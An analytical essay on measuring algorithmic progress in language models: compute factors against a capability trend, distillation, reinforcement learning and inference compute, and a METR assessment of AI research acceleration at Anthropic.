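A model's compute factor expresses its distance from the trend line. It is the training compute at which the line reaches the model's score, divided by the compute the developer used. A model with a factor of 5 scores the same as a model on the line with five times its compute, and a model with a factor of 0.5 scores the same as one with half.

Epoch AI measured how far models fall from the compute trend when it tested its method for inferring undisclosed compute from benchmark scores. It held out models with known compute and estimated their compute from curves fitted to the other models. DeepSeek-V2 was trained with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Epoch inferred 4.6 × 10²⁴ from its scores, 4.6 times the actual figure. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch inferred 2.6 × 10²⁵, 0.7 times the actual figure. The estimates were off by a factor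 of 2.2 on average, even though Epoch fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, so a distance of about a factor of two from the trend is ordinary scatter.

The table below compares ten models with one trend line. The line passes through Llama 3.1 405B and rises 9.2 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute, the average slope from the Rosetta Stone paper. The scores come from Epoch AI, and the factors are calculated from them. The compute range for GPT-4.5 is the hardware estimate, and the range for DeepSeek-V4-Pro assumes 15 to 60 trillion training tokens and 49 billion active parameters.

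| Model | Release | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 113.6 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1 (reference) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.1 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 0.9 to 4 × 10²⁶ | 0.8 to 3.7 |
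| Grok 3 | April 2025 | 139.1 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 140.6 | about 3 × 10²⁴ | 230 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | about 3 × 10²³ | 900 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | 0.4 to 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 340 to 1,400 |

By this measure, xAI's recipe for Grok 3 was no more efficient than OpenAI's recipe for GPT-4 two years earlier, while several models trained with far less compute are roughly 10 to 100 times more efficient. The largest efficiency factors are the least reliable because they depend most on the slope of the trend. Qwen2.5-72B matches Llama's score, so its factor doesn't depend on the slope. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 20 points higher than Llama. If scores rose 13 points per tenfold increase in compute, as they do among the Llama 2 models, its factor would be only about 80 to 310.

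These factors reflect recipe quality and at least three other things: compute that the FLOP count leaves out, such as the training of a teacher model; tuning to benchmarks; and error in the compute figure itself, which can be larger than all the others.

GPT-4.5 may fall below the trend because its training compute was overestimated. In the MMLU-Pro regression by Mertens and colleagues, the model-specific term for GPT-4.5 is 1.3 log-odds below the term for Llama 2 70B, which is equivalent to a 44-fold difference in training compute. But their compute figure for GPT-4.5 is 10 to 44 times higher than the hardware estimate. If the low end of the hardware estimate is right and the other coefficients stay the same, correcting the figure removes the whole shortfall.

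A low factor can also mean that the benchmarks don't measure what the compute improved. The Interconnects newsletter post *GPT-4.5* notes that OpenAI promoted the model for fewer hallucinations (confident false statements) and better emotional intelligence, both hard for users to judge by trying it.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. At the average slope, that difference is equivalent to about 28 times more compute. It is equivalent to 16 times more at the Llama 2 slope and 106 times more at the Llama 3.1 slope. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which would make the efficiency gain larger still. If GPT-5 used half as much, for example, the gain at the average slope would be 56-fold.

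Epoch attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Then, with new methods for training reasoning models, increasing post-training compute by a given factor improved performance at least as much as increasing pretraining compute by the same factor. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

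OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, or post-trained a smaller model until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch argues that OpenAI lacked the time, the experimental compute and the post-training data. Post-training experiments take more compute on a larger model, because the model has to attempt many tasks during training. Anthropic's models were also beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch is inferring this from outside the company, but its explanation fits what OpenAI released.

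The release dates make the jump look more sudden than it was. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, but Epoch AI thinks its training probably ran from May to September 2024, and *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a news report on the launch, gives its knowledge cutoff as October 2023. GPT-5 came out about eleven months after that training run ended. If reasoning methods account for a factor of 10, other improvements must account for a factor of 2.8 to 5.6. Pretraining progress at the loss-based rate of 2.7 times a year would contribute a factor of about 2.5. This crude calculation leaves little of the jump unexplained.

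GPT-5 was probably not cheaper to develop. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Training compute covers only the final run, so it excludes the experiments that produced some of that run's efficiency.

Many commentators took the two releases as evidence that scaling had stopped working. According to Transformer, the press had already run headlines in late 2024 that scaling was dead, and GPT-4.5's poor reception seemed to confirm this. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

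In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted lines relating benchmark scores to pretraining compute for eight Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 405 billion parameters and were released within eight months. GPT-4.5 scored on or slightly above those lines when they were extended to its compute, assumed to be ten times GPT-4's. The blogger thinks people were disappointed with GPT-4.5 because they compared it with the many models released since GPT-4, which had improved by cheaper means. OpenAI's launch video showed GPT-4.5 scoring below o3-mini, a model 50 times cheaper.

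The capability scores are consistent with the main result. GPT-4.5 scores 11.4 ECI points above GPT-4, a gain equivalent to about 17 times more compute. If OpenAI used ten times more compute, scaling produced most of that gain, and better training recipes contributed a factor of only 1.7 in almost two years. That is surprisingly little, since Ho and colleagues estimate that better recipes add a factor of 6 a year, or 36 over two years.

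On this point tmychow is too generous to GPT-4.5. A second version of the test starts from GPT-4, assumes that efficiency improves fourfold a year, and reportedly predicts almost the same scores. On the ECI, the same assumptions would put GPT-4.5 about 20 points above GPT-4. One reader of the post also objected that post-training had become more effective since GPT-4, and perhaps more focused on the tests. Without the base models, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of GPT-4.5's 11-point gain came from pretraining.

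Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, also rejected the idea that pretraining was finished. He expected it to resume once each further gain from reasoning training required a multiple of the compute, as gains from pretraining already did. Epoch similarly predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's loss series fell steeply in 2026, which fits a return to larger pretraining runs, but OpenAI published it without compute figures.

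### Small models with large teachers

The models furthest above the trend line tend to be small. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, developers whose models are ten times larger have a compute factor 6.6 lower, although the estimate is too noisy to be statistically significant. The researchers suggest this is because experiments are easier to repeat at small scale. Distillation is another likely cause.

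DistilBERT nearly matched its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That is a 33-fold efficiency gain if only the student's own training is counted. Adding BERT's training compute brings the total to 103% of BERT's, so the gain disappears. If developers had used BERT to train ten such students and divided its training compute equally among them, each student would account for 13%, a gain of nearly 8-fold.

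No accounting rule settles whether a student model's training compute should include its teacher's, because someone who already has the teacher needs to train only the student, while anyone starting from nothing must train both. Databases record only the student's compute, so a regression on their data attributes the effect of the teacher's compute to the student's recipe. Mertens and colleagues do this openly, listing teacher models among the things that make up a developer's "secret sauce".

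Microsoft's Phi series shows that small models can score high when trained with synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Phi-3-small, with 7.4 billion parameters, came out five days after Meta's Llama 3 8B in April 2024 and scores 5.3 ECI points higher, equivalent to nearly four times more compute. Phi-4 scores 131, two points above Llama 3.1 405B, though their 90% intervals overlap.

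Counting the compute used to generate Phi-4's synthetic data would cut its compute factor by only a fifth. The compute used to train the models that generated that data is probably a much larger omission. Some of Phi's lead may also come from tuning to benchmarks.

Unlike a better training recipe, distillation doesn't advance the frontier. Epoch AI points out that a developer whose training run matches the largest so far can't use distillation to surpass the best existing model, because there is no stronger teacher to copy. Multiplying a frontier developer's compute by a 33-fold distillation gain would therefore produce a meaningless figure for effective compute.

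The rule has exceptions when a developer combines distillation with other training. Ho and colleagues suspect that OpenAI partly distilled o3, which scores 147 on the ECI, from GPT-4.5, which scores 138. Reasoning training presumably accounts for most of o3's lead, but if they are right, part of a record-setting model's score would come from a huge training run that its own FLOP count omits. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that GPT-4.5's training data also included text from smaller models.

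Outsiders can rarely check whether a larger model helped train a smaller one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unusually clear when he said that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not involved any larger or more expensive model. gpt-oss-20b has a compute factor of 900 relative to the trend line, but that figure alone can't distinguish a very good training recipe from help by OpenAI's larger models.

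### Large runs below the line

Grok 3 is the clearest case of a large run with a disappointing score. Epoch AI rates its compute estimate for the model as high-precision because it rests on training time, available hardware and statements from xAI. The run used about 140 times more compute than DeepSeek-V3. At the average slope, Grok 3 should score almost 20 ECI points higher than DeepSeek-V3, but it scores only 6 points higher.

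xAI seems to have repeated the pattern with Grok 4, which used about five times the compute of GPT-5 for a similar score. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that the company had tried to brute-force its way to a result, since algorithms are hard and money is "costly, but easy". Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth may be another example. Epoch's preliminary estimate is 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than for Llama 3.1 405B, yet according to Epoch AI it didn't clearly beat the best models from competing laboratories.

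Llama 3.1 405B looks inefficient beside Qwen2.5-72B, which reached the same ECI score two months later with about a fifth of the compute. The Llama model's lead over its 70-billion-parameter version is also only half of what the average slope predicts.

An imbalance between parameters and training text can also put a model below the trend line. Many models built before the Chinchilla correction had too many parameters for their text, while recent open models tend to have too few. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that sparse mixture-of-experts models use compute best at about 240 training tokens per active parameter. Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had about 500, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 had about 400.

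Both models should therefore be somewhat less capable than their FLOP count allows, but their sparse design more than offsets this. The commenter estimates that GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times as much raw compute as these two models, or 70 to 140 times as much after adjusting for sparsity and excess text. Both still score higher than GPT-4.5. The commenter's compute figure for GPT-4.5 is somewhat high, since the hardware estimate implies a raw ratio of 30 to 130.

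Open-weight models from 2026 also show gaps. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, six weeks after DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores 143.1 on the ECI, compared with 149.2 for V4-Pro. At the average slope of ECI against training compute, Nvidia's recipe would be as efficient as DeepSeek's only if Nemotron used less than about a quarter of V4-Pro's compute.

### Dropping or keeping distilled models

Researchers have to decide whether to include such models when fitting the trend. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because they wanted to know how capability depends on the compute of the final training run, and the teacher model's compute would distort that relationship. They also left out software scaffolds built for a particular benchmark, which would give a model an unrepresentative score.

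They then repeated the analysis with the distilled models included, partly because they couldn't say how much synthetic data should disqualify a model. The table gives the yearly efficiency gain with and without these models. Qwen 2.5 appears only in the analysis that includes them.

| Slope from | Most capable models, distilled dropped | Most capable models, distilled kept | Most efficient models, distilled dropped | Most efficient models, distilled kept |
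|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5 times | 5 times | 8 times | 9 times |
| Llama 2 | 4 times | 3 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 20 times | 20 times | 30 times | 30 times |
| Qwen 2.5 | – | 8 times | – | 10 times |

Removing the known distilled models lowered the central estimate from about 6 times a year to about 5. A small change is expected among the most capable models, because distilled models are usually cheaper, weaker versions of frontier models and rarely set capability records. It is more surprising among the most efficient models, where distillation should help most. Part of the reason may be that some undisclosed distilled models remained in the sample.

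Outliers have more influence on methods, such as Scher's, that follow a few record-setting models. In the Rosetta Stone estimate, keeping or dropping distilled models changes the result far less than the choice of compute slope does.

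## Reasoning models, post-training and the choice of compute measure

The compute figures in these plots cover pretraining and usually little else. Until 2024 this made little difference, because post-training took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and leaving out the same small share for every model hardly moves the points on a logarithmic axis. Models also answered immediately or after a short explanation, so the compute used for an answer depended mostly on the model's size.

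Developers train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. This adds training compute that developers rarely disclose. The finished model then writes thousands of tokens before it answers, which adds inference compute.

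Pretraining compute soon stopped predicting scores well. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times its training compute. At the average slope from the Rosetta Stone paper, three times more compute should add less than 0.19 capability units, but o3 scores 0.91 units above GPT-4. The remainder, equivalent to about 75 times more compute, must have come from better recipes or uncounted compute.

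### Expressing a training method as compute

Before reasoning models existed, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much extra training compute would give the same improvement as methods applied after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better prompts. Their paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, relied on published results rather than new experiments, so many of its figures are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use tools such as a calculator, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times more compute to train, so learning to use tools was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute.

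Most of the surveyed methods improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would have, and some as much as using more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. The gains were often narrow, however. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human examples and preferences, improved at following instructions as much as it would have with more than 3,900 times the training compute, but it did not improve on many other language tasks.

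Davidson and colleagues listed inference costs separately, and some of the methods with larger gains were expensive to run. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and submitting the one that a second model rated highest improved performance as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training compute, but each answer cost about 200 times as much. Asking a model to reason step by step matched a more than 9-fold increase and made answers about 10 times as expensive. Training compute leaves out these inference costs, which is a larger problem for reasoning models.

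### Ho and Berg's tenfold estimate

In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied this method to reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted a sigmoid relating pretraining compute to benchmark score for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to convert the score gap between GPT-4o and o1 into an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o, and Ho and Berg thought o1 had most likely taken less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o.

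On GPQA Diamond, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 was about 9 times. The estimates for MATH Level 5 and for OTIS Mock AIME, an imitation of the AIME competition, were also around 10 times. Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave gains between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate near 10. That comparison assumes the newer model is the older one plus reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed.

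Later GPT models also had better pretraining recipes, which makes the fitted curve too steep and biases the estimate downward. Ho and Berg had too few data points to repeat the exercise for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok. DeepSeek's case is further complicated because the company partly distilled V3, the base of its reasoning model R1, from an earlier version of R1.

Ho and Berg compared the average scores of matched reasoning and non-reasoning models on the benchmarks Epoch tracks. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the others. They barely beat the older trend on GeoBench, which tests identifying where a photograph was taken, and on a creative-writing benchmark. One likely reason is that a program can check a mathematics answer but can't easily grade a short story. Images may be another obstacle,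 although reasoning models do notably better on VPCT, a test of visual physics.

The 10% figure probably understates how much real work is unaffected, because benchmark designers prefer questions with definite answers, and those questions suit this kind of training.

Gains are also uneven in controlled experiments. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. A compute-equivalent for reinforcement learning is therefore specific to the base model and the test.

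### Did the trend break?

A gain this large should show up as a bend in the capability trend. To look for one, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight segments to their Rosetta Stone scores for frontier models and estimated from the data where the segments meet. The break fell in April 2024. Capability rose 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 units a year after it, 1.95 times as fast. At the average compute slope, growth in effective compute increased from about 8-fold to about 60-fold a year.

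The evidence for the break is moderate. The ratio falls just short of the factor of 2 that the team set as its threshold for an acceleration. When they ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. But other measures also show an acceleration. On Epoch AI's own index, progress went from about 8 to 15 points a year at the same date, and METR's time horizons began growing about 40% faster in October 2024.

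Reasoning models could still have caused the break, even though its estimated date of April 2024 is five months before o1-preview. The method could have placed the break too early. If capability jumped in September 2024, a fit with two connected lines would have to start the steeper line before the jump to reach the points after it. With these two slopes, a jump of only 0.14 units would move the break back by five months. The actual jump was probably larger, since o1-mini scores 0.35 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released three months earlier, and the old trend would have added only about 0.09 in that time.

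Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully by allowing a jump. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. It fitted each curve to the earlier models, predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. On the first three measures, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

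WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in trend could easily go undetected. The other three measures lean heavily towards mathematics and programming.

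The split between two lines also doesn't identify a cause, because heavier reinforcement learning, longer answers and visible reasoning steps all arrived within a few months of each other. Some smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines.

### How much compute goes into reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning might have used enough compute that plotting scores against total training compute would put reasoning models back on the line. Few figures for reinforcement learning compute are public, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* collected most of them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives one for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, reproduces a chart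 from xAI's launch of Grok 4.

| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 hours on H800 chips | 3.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | not disclosed | about 100%, judging by the chart |

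The two DeepSeek shares differ fivefold. They describe different versions of the model, and one is based on chip time while the other is an outside estimate that assumes about 2 trillion generated tokens. The low figures for Microsoft and Nvidia don't generalize to frontier models, because both companies first fine-tuned their models on reasoning examples generated by other companies' reasoning models.

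OpenAI's charts show that o3 took 10 times as much compute as o1, almost certainly meaning compute for reinforcement learning, but neither model's absolute amount is public. According to Ho in Epoch AI's newsletter, there was too little public data as of February 2026 to work out a trend in post-training compute. The newest models are no better documented. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, attributes much of the model's jump in ability to larger or better pretraining, but its figure of 10²⁷ FLOP is a guess based on Anthropic's overall supply of chips.

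Even so, the public figures show that counting total training compute changes little. Adding 20% to R1's compute corresponds to less than one ECI point. If reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining, as Grok 4's chart suggests, the total would double, which corresponds to about 2.8 points and is too little to explain a tenfold gain.

### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

The total would matter more if an operation spent on reinforcement learning were worth more than one spent on pretraining. Epoch AI suggested something like this when it wrote that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Ord used OpenAI's charts of AIME scores and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

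On the o1 charts, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. The o3 chart extends the reinforcement learning curve, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from 26% to 88%. Ord concludes that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as tripling the tokens the model uses to answer.

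To compare this with pretraining, he uses two earlier estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute improves performance about as much as 100 times more training compute. Matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would then take about a million times more reinforcement learning, so each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning has the effect of only about 2.2 times more pretraining. This chain of conversions is fragile because one of the two estimates comes from a paper on board games and the slopes for reinforcement learning come from a single mathematics competition.

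Epoch and Ord may both be right about different stages of reinforcement learning's growth. The first increases added little to total compute and helped a lot. If o1's reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raised total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch AI also expected the rapid growth to end, in its case because reinforcement learning would catch up with the rest of training and then grow about fourfold a year.

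Khatri and colleagues measured scaling curves directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on mathematics problems and fitted the success rate on held-out problems with this formula:

success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, a tenfold increase in compute from C_mid raises the share of the gain achieved from 50% to 91%, and another tenfold increase raises it to only 99%.

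Fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training on an 8-billion-parameter model, the curve closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. That is only a doubling of compute, though, and the predictions held for stable recipes.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe. Using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Without this change, no amount of reinforcement learning would reach 0.61, so the change has an unlimited compute-equivalent when measured in reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods look better in small runs but do worse in large ones.

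The results of reinforcement learning also depend on the base model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that, in the same experiments, a larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Operations in pretraining and reinforcement learning are therefore not interchangeable, and total training compute, which adds them together, is a poor summary of a reasoning model's training.

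### One model on three axes

Inference compute is harder to add to the axis than reinforcement learning compute, because it is used every time the model answers, whereas training happens once. DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and uses about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 10,000 tokens. Adding one such answer to the training total has a negligible effect, and adding every answer the model ever gives would make its position on the plot depend on how many customers it has.

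Putting training and inference compute on a single axis requires an exchange rate between them. Ord quotes a rate at which 1,000 times more inference is equivalent to 100 times more training, so multiplying inference by some factor counts as multiplying training by that factor to the power of two-thirds. The rate matters for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, because users can run the model with or without extended thinking, Anthropic's name for a long stretch of reasoning before the answer.

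Ho and Berg found that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the model's gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Split equally on a logarithmic scale, a tenfold gain is two factors of about 3.2. The model writes 2 to 3 times as many tokens as its predecessor when extended thinking is off, and about 30 times as many when it is on, according to Ord's comparison. The table is based on the assumptions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet lies on the trend line and that reasoning training added 20% to training compute. Each entry is a compute factor, where 1 means that the model is on the trend line.

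| Compute on the horizontal axis | Without extended thinking | With extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.2 | 10 |
| Total training | 2.6 | 8 |
| Training and inference, at Ord's exchange rate | 1.4 | 0.9 |

With extended thinking, the same model is far above the line on the first two axes and close to it on the third. If multiplying inference compute by some factor counted the same as multiplying training compute by that factor, the model would fall to 0.3, well below the line.

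The choice of score also matters. On the Rosetta Stone scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest thinking budget is only 0.25 units above the older model, a gain equivalent to 4.4 times more compute. At Ord's exchange rate, its factor would then be about 0.4. The tenfold figure comes from three mathematics and science tests, where reasoning helps most, whereas the composite score includes many other tests.

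A capability score is incomplete without the reasoning effort used to obtain it. Studies that compare each new model's best reasoning setting with each old model's only setting include an increase in inference compute that their training-compute axis doesn't measure.

### New methods or uncounted compute

This gain is arguably real algorithmic progress, because inference compute alone could not have produced it. Before reasoning training, models could not make good use of 30 times as many tokens. Reinforcement learning taught them to do so with little extra training compute, which is an efficiency gain by the usual definition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also better than its predecessor even with extended thinking turned off.

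Ord argues that most of the improvement from the first reasoning models came from their longer answers, which make them more expensive to run. His evidence is that the older Claude model falls only slightly below the newer one's curve of score against tokens. His estimate differs from Ho and Berg's even split largely because he also accounts for the extra tokens that the newer model writes without extended thinking. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks has required models that cost more to run.

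Experiments by Cheng and colleagues support parts of both readings. The researchers compared how often a model solved a problem in one attempt with how often it solved it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Usually, and especially in mathematics, reinforcement learning raised the one-attempt rate but lowered the 1,024-attempt rate. With enough inference compute, the base model solved more problems, so the training had mainly made the model more likely to choose methods it already had. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle the base Qwen model rarely solved, reinforcement learning raised the rate from 3.8% to 9.9% in one attempt and from 34% to 51% in 1,024.

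The gain from reasoning methods counts as progress when measuring how much training compute a developer needs to reach a score, but when measuring the cost of getting work done, a large part of it is compute moved elsewhere. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat the gain as a yearly rate that will continue. Suppose reasoning methods brought a single tenfold gain between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out about 2.4 years apart. Spread evenly, that is 2.6 times a year. Removing it from Ho and colleagues' estimate of 5.9 times a year leaves 2.3, slightly below the loss-based rate of 2.7.

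If the gains came mostly from scaling up reinforcement learning or inference, progress should slow once that scaling becomes expensive. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* considers a scenario in which growth slows in 2026 and returns to its older rate in 2027. Epoch AI's index shows no sign of a slowdown so far. GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 was close to the line fitted to earlier reasoning models. Without compute figures for the newest models, outsiders can't tell whether larger pretraining runs, more reinforcement learning or longer answers kept the score near that line.

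## Evidence from laboratories' internal data

A developer can tell whether a new model's gain came from a larger pretraining run, more reinforcement learning or longer answers, because it knows how many operations each stage took and has benchmark scores for models it never released. It can also train models with an old and a new recipe at the same compute, on a far larger scale than outside researchers can afford.

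In 2026, staff of METR, the outside nonprofit that developed the time-horizon measure, saw this kind of data. They worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

### What METR could see

Anthropic redacted METR's detailed description of the data, but thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces the summary that replaced it. METR saw:

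- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts that AI agents spent on them
- the history of algorithmic efficiency and model strength in pretraining and in reinforcement learning
- training compute in many separate domains
- headcount, and which staff Anthropic credited with which advances
- internal surveys, code output and spending on AI agents

METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded the most sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether.

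The methods in the earlier sections are all attempts to infer the second item on the list from outside. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that a conclusion depended on redacted material, but not what the material was. The public report therefore relies heavily on benchmark scores, which outsiders already use.

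Laboratories' internal data mainly adds unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR worked from records of these models and didn't ask to try them. METR could date an unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees got access to it.

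### About twice the earlier rate

METR measures benchmark performance with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered the redacted evidence and judged overall that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous.

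The interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Composite scores are known to have this weakness, because the newest models differ mainly on the hardest tests. If the index spaces those tests too far apart, recent progress looks faster than it was.

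The estimated acceleration also changes as models are added. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put it at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR got 1.9 by including newer internal models. thezvi concedes that with only the public models, one could still argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then kept growing at the old rate. The internal models make a lasting change of slope more plausible, but three unreleased models are too small a sample to settle the question.

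The estimated acceleration depends even more on the comparison group. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier results are understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It also acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is Anthropic catching up with a trend its competitors were already on.

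AECI and Epoch's index do not always agree. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, Todd notes that Mythos appeared to show six months of progress in two months on an edition of Anthropic's index, while outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's. His best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agentic tasks (those in which the model acts over many steps), while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's.

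An index can also miss progress. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5 in Anthropic's August risk report, about a month of progress. Yet the models had improved a lot on a test of how well they could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't train Model 2 in general skills because it was meant only for internal use.

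### What a faster rise implies for recipes

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in capability. In the equation capability = k × ln(training compute) + b, if compute grows at its old pace and k stays the same, capability can rise faster only if the efficiency offset b does.

Progress in recipes must speed up by a larger factor than capability does, because compute's contribution stays constant. For example, on Ho and colleagues' scale, frontier capability rose 0.55 units a year, of which compute contributed about 0.25 and recipes about 0.30. The table multiplies the total by different acceleration factors and holds compute's contribution constant.

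| Acceleration in capability | Yearly rise in b | Acceleration in b | Yearly compute efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.30 | none | 6 times |
| 1.3 times | 0.46 | 1.6 times | 16 times |
| 1.9 times | 0.79 | 2.7 times | 110 times |
| 3 times | 1.40 | 4.7 times | 4,100 times |

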